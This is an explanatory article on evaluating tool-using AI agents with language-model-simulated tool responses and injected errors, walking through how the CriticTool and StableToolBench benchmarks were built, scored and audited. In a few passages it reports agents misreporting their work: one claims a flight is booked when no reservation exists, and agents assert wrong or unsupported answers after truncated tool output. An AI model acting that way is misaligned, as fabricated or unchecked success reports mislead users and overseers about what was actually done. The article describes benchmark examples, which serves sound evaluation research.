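# Using language models to simulate tool responses and inject errors in agent evaluations, and checking the resulting test data

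## What a simulated tool-use test is made of

A simulated tool-use test measures how well a language model uses software tools when a second language model replaces some or all of the software and writes what it would have returned. The model being tested is called an agent because it works on a task by calling tools and reading the results. An agent might book a flight, query a database or edit a file. Each step depends on the ones before it, so one mistake can ruin the rest of the task. Some tests therefore introduce mistakes on purpose and record what the agent does next.

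This small example, adapted from one in *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how agents handle errors, contains all the parts. A user asks an agent to email a project update to the team and then check the inbox for unread messages. The agent has a list of tools, each documented with a name, a description, its required and optional parameters, and the data it returns. `Email.send` takes an address, a title and a body. The agent writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value (an argument) for each parameter, and the tool returns a response confirming that the email went out. The agent then calls `Email.show` with `only_unread` set to true and reads the list it returns. The ordered record of calls and responses is called the trajectory.

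The tools work on stored data, called the state. Here the state is the mailbox, which `Email.send` changes and `Email.show` reads. The same call can succeed or fail depending on the state. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test phone on which the message-sending tool raises a connection error while cellular service is off. The agent has to turn the service on with a different tool and try again, and in some tasks a low-battery mode prevents it from turning the service on. A careful tester also inspects the state at the end of the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

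### Why builders replace the real tool

A builder could open a real mail account for the email task, but using real services becomes unreliable when a test depends on hundreds of them. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) re-ran four methods on ToolBench, a large test built on public web services, some months after its release. All four scored lower than in the original publication. Many of the failures came from expired services, network faults and rejected credentials, which are not evidence about the agent's ability.

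Real calls also take time and cost money. *GTM* (2025) replaces paid outside services with a purpose-built simulator for both reasons, though its aim is to train agents rather than test them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds safety and privacy as reasons to simulate. An agent with access to a real email account could send the wrong email to a real person.

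A simulated test also needs a supply of failures. Mazumder and Lia (2026) observe in *AgentCheck* that the best-known agent benchmarks assume working tools, while deployed tools time out or return week-old values. A builder who wants to study a timeout cannot wait for one to happen, and can seldom make a live service produce one. Guo and colleagues intercepted calls to a sample of working tools and returned a fixed failure message, and the agents' scores fell substantially. Huang and colleagues repeatedly called the services they could reach to collect real error messages, then had a model write messages for the services they could not reach.

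Ordinary code can also stand in for a real tool, in place of a language model. Li and colleagues distinguish environments that run on explicit code from those in which a neural network predicts what happens next. A small program with a database can imitate a mailbox exactly, but somebody has to write one for every tool. A model needs little more than the tool's documentation, but its responses are not guaranteed to be right.

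Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, go further and reject imitation for this purpose. Their agents work on real files with real permissions, a small but real database and a local web server, and their software interferes only with selected calls. They use this setup because the content of a failure changes what agents do with it. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned truncated but plausible data, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access outright. They criticize hand-written stand-ins with canned error strings, but the criticism also applies to model-written ones. A simulator that returns an explicit error where the real tool would return half the rows without warning gives the agent a different and probably easier problem.

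### Three jobs for language models

Builders use language models for three jobs. The table shows each on the email task, in the order in which the work happens.

| Role | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Error generator | The kind of error wanted (a wrong parameter name) and the correct trajectory up to `Email.send` | The same call with `body` renamed `content` |
| API simulator | The documentation of `Email.send`, some example calls with their responses, and the altered call | A message that `content` is an invalid parameter |
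| Verifier model | The item before and after a change, and a question about it | Yes or No, with a reason |

The error generator has to produce believable errors. Huang and colleagues show it three examples of the same kind of error, taken from what models had done on existing benchmarks, and instruct it to keep the altered call reasonable. For example, an agent might rename `body` to `content`, but probably not to a random string. An error can also go into the tool's response instead of the agent's call. In one of Mazumder and Lia's tasks, which asks for India's current population, their software replaces the tool's figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. This is a silent error, because no error message appears and only the year in the response reveals the change. The email task would also have a silent error if the generator changed the recipient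 to another working address, since the tool would still report success.

The API simulator (an API is the interface through which programs call a service) must detect that `Email.send` has no parameter called `content`. *SynthTools* (2025) describes the simulator's job as returning proper error messages for bad calls and valid responses for good ones that fit the current state of the task. Fitting the current state is the hard part. The prompt that Huang and colleagues wrote for their simulator includes documentation, examples and the present call, but not what happened earlier. That does no harm when the simulator rejects a single email, but if the agent then listed its sent messages, the simulator would have to invent them. The simulator prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) does include the interaction history, which at least makes consistent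 responses possible.

Test builders use the verifier model to check different things. In CriticTool, people filtered the generated errors by hand, including the swap of `body` for `content`. The verifier checks later changes that make the items harder, such as adding chatter and typing errors to a user's request, and judges whether the new version still contains the whole task. If the rewritten request had lost the clause about unread messages, `Email.show` would no longer be the right second step, and the verifier should answer No. In SynthTools, a model judges the simulator's output, thousands of responses at a time.

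### Frozen items and live tests

Builders can present these pieces to an agent in two ways. A frozen item gives the agent the fixed beginning of a trajectory and scores only its next step. On the email task, the agent reads the request, the faulty call with `content` and the error message, then writes one action. The reference answer, which the test counts as correct, names the error as a wrong parameter key and repeats `Email.send` with `body`. An agent that moves straight on to `Email.show` has ignored the error. CriticTool also has an error-free version of the item, where `Email.show` is correct, which catches agents that report errors where there are none.

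In a live test, the agent starts from the user's request, and the simulator answers each tool call as it arrives. The agent may take steps nobody foresaw, so the builder usually scores the final state or a few necessary events along the way.

Frozen items are inexpensive and identical for every agent, and a person can read every simulated response before the test begins. Their weakness is that the agent has to continue from a history it didn't produce. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), on agents that operate phones, sets out two assumptions behind such items. The first is that what the agent sees is fixed and the agent stays on the reference path. The second is that a history produced by someone else, perhaps without the reasoning behind it, is an adequate substitute for the agent's own. Lu and colleagues object that a predefined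 dialogue cannot show how an agent performs under its own policy. An agent that would never have written `content` is still scored on recovering from that mistake. Recovery is a real skill, but the score doesn't measure how often the agent would need it.

Live tests have no borrowed history, but a simulator makes up the tool responses as the test runs, so nobody has reviewed them in advance. The simulator may contradict itself between calls or respond differently to two agents that make the same call, and then part of the difference in their scores comes from the simulator. Lu and colleagues measured a problem close to this in 1,032 conversations where GPT-4o played the user, not the tool. With only the user's goal in its prompt, it made things up in 12.4% of conversations and broke its instructions in 6.2%. A fuller prompt with worked examples reduced these rates to about 7% and 0.8%. Newer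 models may well do better, but a builder would have to measure that.

A live agent may also never make the call that triggers the fault, as happened in 118 of 2,100 runs in the experiments of Kaynar and colleagues. Even when the fault does occur, the agent's choices determine how fair the test is. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline tool that reports a successful change to a reservation but leaves the reservation unchanged. One agent rereads the reservation before speaking to the customer, another rereads it afterwards, and a third never rereads it. All three received the same fault, but only the first had seen the contrary evidence when it spoke to the customer.

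An agent's results can differ between the two forms. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' decisions on the same scenarios in a static and an interactive version. Of the eight combinations of model and surrounding software with enough data, seven did better in the static version, by 5 to 22 percentage points, and one did 10 points worse. For Claude Opus 5, the gap was 5 points with one set of surrounding software and 22 with another. The static version asked agents to judge a proposed action rather than write the next call, so these figures are only a rough guide to how far results on frozen items differ from interactive results.

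Several test builders combine the two forms. Mazumder and Lia first record a clean run of the task, without the injected error. They then run the agent again on the recorded responses with one altered, and send its calls to the real tools once it leaves the recorded path. Comparing the two runs shows what the error changed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs runs in the same way to estimate the effect of a well-formed but wrong argument. He et al. keep everything the same up to the error and let the agent act freely after it.

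### Three things that can be wrong

An agent may fail a test item because the item itself is faulty. The fault can be in any of three parts of the item, and each part needs a different fix.

The simulated response can be wrong. Suppose the simulator receives the call with `content` and reports that the email was sent. This could happen because the CriticTool simulator prompt contains instructions to check parameters strictly but also to return a response that reflects the tool's intended function "even if the input parameters are incorrect". The agent would see a successful send and reasonably go on to the inbox, while the scoring rule still requires a second email. The builder has to correct the response, ideally against the real tool, and then recheck everything that depended on it.

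The injected error can be wrong even when the response is faithful. If the mail tool accepted `content` as another name for `body`, the swap would break nothing. Kaynar and colleagues' truncation fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance because the response was a single row with nothing to cut. They keep such runs in their totals, so some of the successes they count may be runs with no fault to overcome. The fix is to move the error or drop the item.

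The reference answer can be wrong or too narrow even when the other two parts are sound. An agent that resends the email with `body` but does not name the category of error has done what the user wanted, yet CriticTool marks it down for correcting without reflecting. Whether that is fair depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Anthropic gives a clearer example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where an agent can fail because the scoring code looks for a script at a file path that the task never mentioned. Anthropic advises suspecting the task when a capable model fails every one of many attempts. A test's label noise consists of its wrong or disputable reference answers and error categories. These faults are often the easiest to fix because the builder can correct the answer and rescore saved trajectories without new runs.

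The order of work follows from these dependencies. A builder first decides where each tool's responses will come from and checks any simulator against the real tool. The builder then writes and places the errors, and decides which agent reactions will count as noticing an error, recovering from it or ignoring it. The reference answers and the scoring rule must be checked separately before anyone reviews and filters the finished items. Last, the builder looks for traces of the simulating model, which may favour some agents or reveal that the test is artificial. CriticTool is a useful first case because it uses GPT-4o in all three roles.

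## How the CriticTool benchmark was built, step by step

CriticTool tests what an agent does in the step right after something goes wrong. Huang and colleagues built it in four phases: they collected correct trajectories, put errors into them, obtained a tool response to each error, and made some of the items harder. They posted a preprint in June 2025 and published a revised version that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The two versions describe the filtering of generated errors differently, which affects how far a reader can trust the data.

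### The starting trajectories

Huang and colleagues took the correct trajectories from two existing benchmarks, BFCL v3 and T-Eval. BFCL v3, the third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, covers tasks with several steps and several user turns. T-Eval splits tool use into skills such as planning, retrieval and review. The two benchmarks provided 203 APIs grouped into 23 tools. For example, `Email.send` and `Email.show` are two APIs of one tool. Both benchmarks include the correct call at every step, so anyone who inserts an error into a call already has the correct version.

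In BFCL's multi-turn tasks, "calling the real tool" can mean running an existing simulation of a travel or messaging service. Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the same family of tasks in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* and describes their environments as Python objects that run locally and hold state. Huang and colleagues describe the APIs as real-world, which overstates how real they are in these tasks.

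It is unclear how many trajectories were kept after filtering. Huang and colleagues report collecting 733, and then write in an appendix that they "manually filter out 485 trajectories that contain no errors". They probably mean that they kept these 485, because they report in the main text that they removed trajectories with wrong annotations or failed calls. Taken literally, "filter out" would mean that they discarded the 485 good trajectories and kept the other 248. The source benchmarks contain 200 and 553 basic trajectories, so 733 is nearly all of both and looks like a count from before any filtering. However, they also write in the same appendix that the finished base items come from "733 high-quality tool-call trajectories", and both sentences are unchanged in the published version.

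The 1,490 base items average about two per trajectory if the team used all 733 trajectories, three if it used 485 and six if it used 248. This matters when analysing the scores, because items cut from the same trajectory share a request and a set of tools and therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of items from separate trajectories.

The team then rewrote all the trajectories and documentation into one format, and clarified the documentation where it was vague. Each agent step became a small object in JSON (a standard text format for structured data) with a tool name and arguments, and a `FinishAction` ended the task. These changes keep agents from failing over formatting, but they also remove a common cause of real mistakes, which the team tries to put back in a later phase.

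### Five kinds of error

Before generating any test data, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models on samples from four benchmarks and sorted the failures into five patterns. They illustrate these with a user who wants to reserve a meeting room for 19:00 using a tool called `reserve_meeting_room`.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection error | The agent picks an existing tool that does not suit the task | It calls `book_hotel` |
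| Tool hallucination error | The agent calls a tool that does not exist | It calls `book_meeting_room` |
| Parameter key error | The agent omits a required parameter or adds an unknown one | It adds a `theme` |
| Parameter value error | The parameter is right but its value is not | It writes "7:00pm" where the tool expects 19:00 |
| Environment error | The call is correct and the service fails | The connection resets |

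The paper groups the first four as internal errors, because the agent makes them, and calls the last one external.

The boundaries between the internal patterns are less firm than they look in the table. In one of the team's own examples, the task is to find information about an author named John Smith. The reference call looks up the author's ID from the name, but the agent called the tool that takes an ID and gave it "John Smith". The agent chose the wrong tool, since the lookup should have come first, and also passed a wrong value, since a name is not an ID. Both categories are defensible, but an agent being tested loses the point for naming the category if it picks the one that doesn't match the label.

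The patterns also differ in how often they occur naturally. In the pilot runs on BFCL and T-Eval, GPT-4o made 99 wrong-tool errors and 29 wrong-value errors, but it never invented a tool or got a parameter name wrong. Most examples of those last two patterns came from NESTFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, and from all four models together. Huang and colleagues generated more of them because their pilot used mainly strong models, and weaker agents might make mistakes that the pilot had missed. Even so, a score that averages over the patterns does not estimate how well an agent would handle its usual mix of errors.

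### GPT-4o writes the mistakes

For each internal item, Huang and colleagues cut off a correct trajectory after a randomly chosen step. They gave GPT-4o the steps up to that point, an error pattern and the three example errors, and it rewrote only the last call "so that an error occurs and matches the error category".

The prompt also requires that the mistaken assistant's reasoning stay "clear and reasonable" and that the error have "some relevance to the correct dialog". Three examples are a narrow base, however. If most of the observed value errors were numbers written as text, GPT-4o would tend to produce more errors of that kind, and CriticTool lists this as a bias that had to be filtered for.

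Two omissions in the prompt matter more. It doesn't require GPT-4o to confirm that the new call would fail or leave the user's task undone. GPT-4o also returns only the altered call, without saying what it changed or why the change is wrong. The error category in the reference answer is therefore the one the builder requested. If GPT-4o misunderstood the request or produced a call that happens to work, only the later filter could catch it. Anyone copying this design could ask for an extra field stating the error's expected consequence, which reviewers could check against the tool's response.

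### The tool responds to the mistake

The original trajectory contains no response to an altered call, so Huang and colleagues had to get one another way. They first searched a cache for a stored response to the same tool with the same parameters. If they found none, they called the real API if they could reach it. If that also failed, GPT-4o simulated the API's response. They took this order from StableToolBench. They don't report how many responses came from each source, so readers can't compare agents' scores on simulated and real responses.

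The simulator prompt opens with "Imagine you are an API Server", and several of its rules affect every simulated response.

Every simulated tool uses the same output format, a JSON object with an `error` field and a `response` field, and the simulator may fill only one of them. Real tools report errors less consistently. In the team's own examples, a file tool reports a refused permission in its ordinary `text` field, and a Google Scholar tool returns "Fully empty" in one field and an explanation in another. When a call fails, the simulator must put "an explicit error message describing the cause" in the `error` field. A simulated tool that follows this rule tells the agent what went wrong, whereas a real tool may return only an empty list after a bad query, leaving the agent to work out the cause.

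The next rule sets the length at "around 100 to 200 words, containing rich information", but the sentence after it reads "Keep Your answer short and simple." The real email tool in CriticTool confirms a sent message with "Send mail successfully." A simulated confirmation of 100 words would have to include invented details, which an agent could then use.

For environment errors, the prompt lists exceeded rate limits, refused permissions, used-up quotas, timeouts and connection failures, and adds "Please randomly select one kind of error above". The scoring rule requires the same behaviour in every case, although retrying makes sense after a timeout and is usually pointless after a refused permission. In one published item, about fetching articles, a single error message reports a denied permission and an unreachable site, and advises trying again later.

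The prompt's conflicting instructions on bad arguments, which could lead the simulator to report the failed `content` email as a success, can also make it report a failure where many real services would accept the call. Under the instruction to "strictly validate the parameters", a value of the wrong type counts as an error, even if it is only the text "5" in place of the number 5. Much real software would convert one to the other and continue. The prompt does not specify which instruction takes priority, so the outcome may vary from item to item.

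### Making items harder

Huang and colleagues next selected items at random and complicated each one with two to four of the following changes. *Long Context* inserts unrelated conversations before the user's request, such as a summarising task of about 800 tokens (the word fragments that models read). *Extra Tools* adds randomly chosen tools to the list. For *Noisy Query*, GPT-4o rewrites the request with irrelevant remarks, wordy phrasing and typing errors. For *Harder Tools*, GPT-4o rewrites the documentation to make it worse. The average length of the items rose from 1,291 to 2,387 tokens.

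The reference answer stays the same throughout, so the changes must not alter the task. GPT-4o checked this with one yes-or-no question per change, a step called equivalence verification.

| Change | Question to GPT-4o | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Long Context | Will the inserted text affect the task? | No |
| Extra Tools | Do the old and new lists contain particularly similar functions? | No |
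| Noisy Query | Does the new request contain all of the old tasks, without ambiguity? | Yes |
| Harder Tools | Do both documents have the same parameters and meaning? | Yes |

The passing answer is "No" for the first two changes in the table and "Yes" for the other two. A script that treats every "Yes" as a pass would keep the bad items and discard the good ones for the first two changes. A verifier model that tends to answer "Yes" would reject too many items of the first two kinds and accept too many of the other two. Phrasing all four questions so that "Yes" passes would prevent the script error, and adding items with known faults would reveal the verifier's bias.

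The Noisy Query question has a more serious gap, because it tests only whether the new request contains everything in the old one, and not whether the new request adds anything. In the paper's example, the original request is to email the team about the features of a film and then book a meeting room. In the rewritten request, the user asks for the plot, the main characters and the key action sequences, and wants a confirmation once the booking is done. This version passes because it contains the whole original task. But an agent that follows it should write a different email, and the reference answer still contains the old one.

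The paper describes Harder Tools as degrading the documentation, and its example cuts a full description of the email tool down to "send a email". But the actual prompt allows GPT-4o to make the description more verbose and forbids changing its meaning. Longer documentation with the same meaning can help an agent, and some models did score slightly higher after this change. Of the four changes, Harder Tools lowered scores the least and Long Context lowered them the most.

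### What the filter removed

Only 18.63% of the generated error data passed filtering. If that rate refers to the 1,490 base items, the team started with about 8,000 candidates and discarded more than 6,500. Anyone building a similar test should expect to discard a similar share.

Huang and colleagues are less clear about who or what did the discarding. In the preprint, they attribute the 18.63% to "rigorous manual filtering" of all the generated errors. In the published paper, they give the same figure for two stages combined. In the first stage, software checked syntax and patterns and searched for keywords that mark meaningless requests, and a language model looked for requests whose intent had shifted. People then reviewed what was left. They give no separate rate for either stage, so people may have reviewed 8,000 items or far fewer.

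The reviewers were probably the authors. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) answered no to the question about using human annotators. They don't report how many reviewers there were or how often two reviewers agreed on an item.

The published appendix lists four problems the filter targeted: implausible scenarios, such as asking a weather service for stock prices; errors too simple to be realistic; too little variety; and rewritten requests that drift from the original intent. All four concern whether an item looks natural, and the list does not include whether the injected error is really an error, which becomes important in the results.

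The finished benchmark has 1,490 base items, with 1,316 on internal errors and 174 on external errors. The harder set adds 1,250 items, with 1,000 on internal errors and 250 on external errors. A separate version, in which agents write out their reasoning before each call, has 936 base items and 1,250 harder ones.

Huang and colleagues say that CriticTool inherits flaws from BFCL and T-Eval, and that GPT-4o may have introduced its own biases when it generated, complicated and checked the items. They add that relying on such a model is expensive. GPT-4o also ranked first among the agents tested.

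### How the scoring works

The agent receives scores on two dimensions for each internal item: *Reflect*, for noticing the error, and *Correct*, for repairing it. Under *Reflect*, the agent gets a detection point for stating that the last step went wrong and a category point for naming the right error pattern. On error-free versions of an item, it gets the detection point for continuing. Under *Correct*, the agent must call the reference tool, and the arguments it passes are scored from 0 to 1.

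The argument score is too lenient on text that must be exact, such as an email address or a booking code. A missing or extra parameter name reduces the score to zero, and numbers and similar values must match exactly. For text, however, Huang and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and score how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This works for the body of an email, which can be worded in many ways, but a nearly correct address also gets most of the credit, even though the email would go to the wrong place.

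External items have two further dimensions. *Retry* gives a point if the agent's first action repeats the failed call exactly. The agent may repeat it up to three times, and the test returns the same error each time. *Skip or finish* covers whether the agent then stops retrying and either moves on to the next part of the task or reports to the user, depending on the item's instructions.

Those instructions make the test easier than deployment. For internal items, they cover what the agent should do if it finds an error in the last step, and list the four patterns to choose from. For external items, they state the three-retry limit. An agent in ordinary use gets no such hint unless a developer writes one, so the scores measure error handling by an agent that has been warned about possible errors.

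The overall score weights reflect at 0.2, correct at 0.3, retry at 0.05 and skip or finish at 0.45. Averaging the columns within each dimension comes close to reproducing GPT-4o's published total:

| Dimension | GPT-4o's scores | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect | 78.71 (detection), 69.70 (category) | 74.21 | 0.20 | 14.84 |
| Correct | 86.05 (tool), 80.25 (arguments) | 83.15 | 0.30 | 24.95 |
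| Retry | 20.99 | 20.99 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Skip or finish | 92.08 (leaving the loop), 53.66 (tool), 42.67 (arguments) | 62.80 | 0.45 | 28.26 |

The sum is 69.10, against a reported 69.01. The same method comes within 0.2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5, so it is probably close to the one used in the paper. The main table's overall score of 0.13 for ToolLLaMA2-7B is wrong. By the same method, its columns yield about 1.1, and the paper's detailed results give it 1.1 on the base items and 0.6 on the harder ones.

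Retry and skip or finish carry half the weight in the overall score, yet external errors account for only 424 of the 2,740 items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished seventh of fourteen models with 55.83, behind the much older GPT-3.5 at 60.93. On reflect and correct alone, with their weights in the same proportion, it would have come second. It fell to seventh because of the external items, where it left the retry loop only 56% of the time. In the version with written reasoning, it left the loop on 94% of base items. Anyone who chooses a model by overall score is therefore relying largely on the 15% of items that concern failed services.

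### The results, and the errors nobody flagged

The scores are out of date, since the newest models tested are from 2024. GPT-4o scored highest, followed by Qwen2.5-72B with 65.70 and LLaMA3.1-70B with 65.21. Three models that other teams had trained specifically for tool use scored lowest, between 0.13 and 33.78. Huang and colleagues suspect that this narrow training had damaged the models' general abilities. Every model scored lower on the harder items, with GPT-4o falling from 70.9 to 65.2. Small gaps between models mean little, because Huang and colleagues report no error bars. Their checklist explains that variability "is not a focus of the study".

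Later models may have the same weakness. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 968 dialogues containing injected errors. The models reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse on their own mistakes than when criticising somebody else's dialogue.

CriticTool's most interesting results are for wrong-tool errors. The table shows how often four of the stronger models flagged each kind of internal error, and their scores for correcting wrong-tool errors.

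| Model | Wrong tool flagged | Invented tool flagged | Wrong parameter name flagged | Wrong value flagged | Wrong tool, correction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 98% | 80% | 86% | 59 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 14% | 95% | 91% | 92% | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 56 |

No model in the test flagged wrong tools more often than Qwen2.5-72B did.

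Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to missing error messages. An agent that invents a tool or misspells a parameter gets an error message, but one that picks the wrong tool and fills it in properly gets a normal response. Later evidence supports this explanation. Kraishan ran six newer models through 1,920 trials on BFCL tasks and found that agents treated a tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error, 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. The wrong values were wrong by construction, so disputed labels can't account for the difference. The flag rates above 90% for wrong values in CriticTool also fit the explanation. A wrong but valid value, such as another person's address, would produce no error message, so the high rates suggest that few of CriticTool's value errors were of this kind. Value errors that produce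 no error message can be more damaging. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, one wrong argument raised the rate of wrong final answers by 22.0 points overall, and by 44.7 points where the call ran without an error.

But silence may not explain the whole gap. Kraishan's explicit and silent faults differ by about 33 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's rate for wrong tools is at least 57 points below its rate for anything else. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ. Another possible explanation is that some of the "wrong" tools were acceptable. An agent might search for a contact before emailing, or list a folder before copying a file. These calls don't match the reference step, but they aren't mistakes.

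Several details suggest this. The generator was not required to show that its altered call would harm the task, and the filter did not check for harmless ones. The correction scores are also far higher than the flag rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged one wrong tool in ten but scored 56 on correcting them, so it often called the reference tool next without declaring any error. It may have noticed the mistake and ignored the reporting format, or it may equally have treated the odd call as a detour and continued the task. In the pilot, GPT-4o made 70 wrong-tool errors in 213 BFCL cases but only 29 in 470 T-Eval cases. Either choosing the right tool is much harder in BFCL, or its reference paths exclude more good alternatives. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited a later version of BFCL and three other benchmarks. Experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts,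 partly because some reference answers were wrong and some valid alternative paths were rejected.

A builder could separate the two explanations with the existing items. Reviewers would first read each wrong-tool item without knowing how any agent had answered it, and decide whether the call sets the task back or is a reasonable step. The builder could then rescore the saved answers on the harmful calls alone, without new runs. If Qwen2.5-72B still flags about 37% of them, acceptable tools were not the reason. If its rate rises towards 90%, most of the gap came from acceptable calls labelled as errors. A second test would run each harmful call twice, once with the normal response and once with a message that the tool does not suit the request. If the model flags many more calls when it sees the message, that would directly confirm the paper's explanation. Both tests also need the rate at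 which the same model flags error-free steps. A model that raises false alarms on a quarter of correct steps, as Kraishan's agents did, has detected much less than a 37% flag rate suggests.

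## Choosing where the tool responses come from

A test builder can get tool responses from five main sources. The table lists them in order, starting with the one closest to the real tool.

| Source | What it costs | What it cannot do | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live call to the real tool | Fees, waiting time and upkeep of accounts | Guarantee the same response next month, or fail on request | For a few dependable tools, and for checking the other sources |
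| Replay of a recorded response | Collecting the records in advance | Answer an unrecorded call, or reflect a change the agent has made | For read-only tools with predictable calls |
| A model that adapts a recorded response | The records, plus a search and a model call for each miss | Guarantee that the parts it changes are true | For calls that differ from a record only in wording or format |
| A model trained on real requests and responses | Thousands of records and a training run | Supply database contents it has never seen | For a large, fixed set of tools with plenty of records |
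| A model prompted with documentation only | One model call per response | Reproduce behaviour that the documentation omits | When there are no records and no access to the tool |

Ordinary code can also simulate tool responses. A small program with its own database is often the best replacement for a tool that changes stored data.

Most large tests combine several sources and try the closest available one first. CriticTool does so too, in an order that comes from StableToolBench.

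### Cache, real API, simulator

Guo and colleagues released StableToolBench in March 2024 because the services behind ToolBench were becoming less reliable. They had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. This figure understates the services' reliability, because about a quarter of all the calls failed due to errors in processing the local copy of the documentation, which the team later fixed. Excluding those calls, the success rate is about 60%.

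For each call, StableToolBench tries its cache of earlier responses, then the real API and finally a simulator. The simulator is GPT-4 Turbo, which receives the API's documentation and up to five real calls to it. StableToolBench saves every new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same text.

The cache held 164,980 records after filtering, and 83% of them came from the team's own new experiments. The software saves both real and simulated responses, so a cached response is repeatable but may be simulated. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the records were simulated. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning for groups, logs simulated responses in a separate file, and researchers can later repeat those calls on the real tools. In *SEAL*, Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) replaced every real response with a cached GPT-4 simulation, accepting some invented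 information to make the tests repeatable.

The simulator prompt in StableToolBench requires the error field to "remain empty". The model must also write a useful response even if the example responses are mostly error messages. This suits a test of whether agents can complete tasks with working tools, but not a test of error handling, because even a bad call would appear to succeed. Researchers who reuse the simulator to study errors need to rewrite these instructions first.

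Some tasks are impossible even with reliable tool responses, such as a request to find a restaurant that the user never names. Guo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on whether each task was solvable, and kept 765 of 1,100. On a sample of 100 tasks with human labels, the three models were right 80%, 82% and 71% of the time, so some impossible tasks probably remain.

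### How much a cache covers

A large cache can still miss most of an agent's calls. Guo and colleagues ran eight agents (four models, each with two planning methods) against three fixed versions of their cache. The table shows the share of calls that each version could answer.

| Version of the cache | Four agents with earlier runs in the cache | Four agents with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench's original records only | about 12% | 11–12% |
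| Intermediate version, with 92% of the final records | 35–36% | 35% |
| Final version | 97% | 76–91% |

The last 8% of the records raised coverage from about a third of the calls to at least three quarters. Those records probably came from similar agents working on the same tasks. If so, which agents' calls are in the cache affects coverage more than the size of the cache does.

This can make a comparison between agents unfair. With the final cache, some agents received stored responses to 97% of their calls, while one newer agent received them for only 76%. The newer agent therefore depended on live services and the simulator for about a quarter of its calls. A builder should publish each agent's cache hit rate next to its score.

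Recording calls from a variety of agents helps. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several models several times on 1,100 travel tasks with ten real tools, and stored about 200,000 responses. An agent might still ask about "Beijing City" where the record has "Beijing". When a call has no match, their software finds the eight recorded calls with the most similar arguments, and a model writes a new response based on them. Ordinary code also checks every call for missing fields, wrong types and values out of range, and records invalid calls as the agent's errors. It is sensible to use code rather than a model for these checks, because fixed rules apply the same standard to every agent.

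*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of map assistants, first looks for a stored response to exactly the same request, then for a response to a similar one, and has a model write a response only if both searches fail. The similarity search is risky because a request for hotels near one station might return the stored hotels near another, giving the agent a silent error that nobody had planned. A strict similarity threshold reduces this risk, and place names and dates should have to match exactly.

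Bai and colleagues also ran 100 of their tasks with live responses and again with stored or simulated ones. Two agents scored 1.1 and 3.0 percentage points higher at choosing tools with the stored or simulated responses, while some other scores went down. The team attributes the gains to live responses sometimes being empty or incomplete. The differences are small and reported without error bars. But if that explanation is right, replay removes some of the faults that agents meet in ordinary use, and a builder who wants to test for them has to add them back deliberately.

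### Stable scores and believable responses

Guo and colleagues tested their fallback by disabling 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools. Doing this without a simulator had lowered scores substantially. When the simulator answered for the disabled tools, none of the eight agents' scores changed by more than two points as the share of disabled tools rose from zero to half.

The experiment shows that service failures no longer affected the scores. It doesn't show that agents received the same information as before, because a simulator that always returned something useful could also keep scores steady, even if its facts were wrong. The choice of simulator had a somewhat larger effect, with one agent's score ranging from 73.2 to 77.3 when the team changed the version of GPT-4 Turbo and the randomness of its output. A gap of that size between two agents would be weak evidence that one was better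 if they had been tested with different simulators.

The team also had three people compare a real response with a simulated one for each of 70 APIs and choose the one that looked more like real API output. They could not tell the two apart well and tended to choose the simulated one. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, one person judged that 90% followed the documentation reasonably and 6% did not, and was uncertain about the rest. At a 6% fault rate, if faults were independent, about 27% of tasks with five simulated calls would contain at least one faulty response.

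The people in the first test had only descriptions of the APIs, so they could judge whether a response was believable but not whether it was right. Guo and colleagues argue that believable responses are enough, because a simulated weather service only has to return a reasonable temperature. That is true if the agent's task is to report the temperature. But if the simulator invents a flight number and the agent passes it to a real booking service, the booking will fail and the agent will appear to be at fault. Tools that exchange identifiers should therefore draw on the same source or share the same records.

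Guo and colleagues were also concerned that a simulator might return much the same text every time. They plotted real and simulated responses from 246 APIs by similarity of meaning, and the two sets covered much the same area. They then made five different calls to each of 60 simulated APIs, and only two APIs returned the same response twice. A real search tool would return the same empty list for many failed searches, so two may be too few, but they give no count for the real APIs to compare it with.

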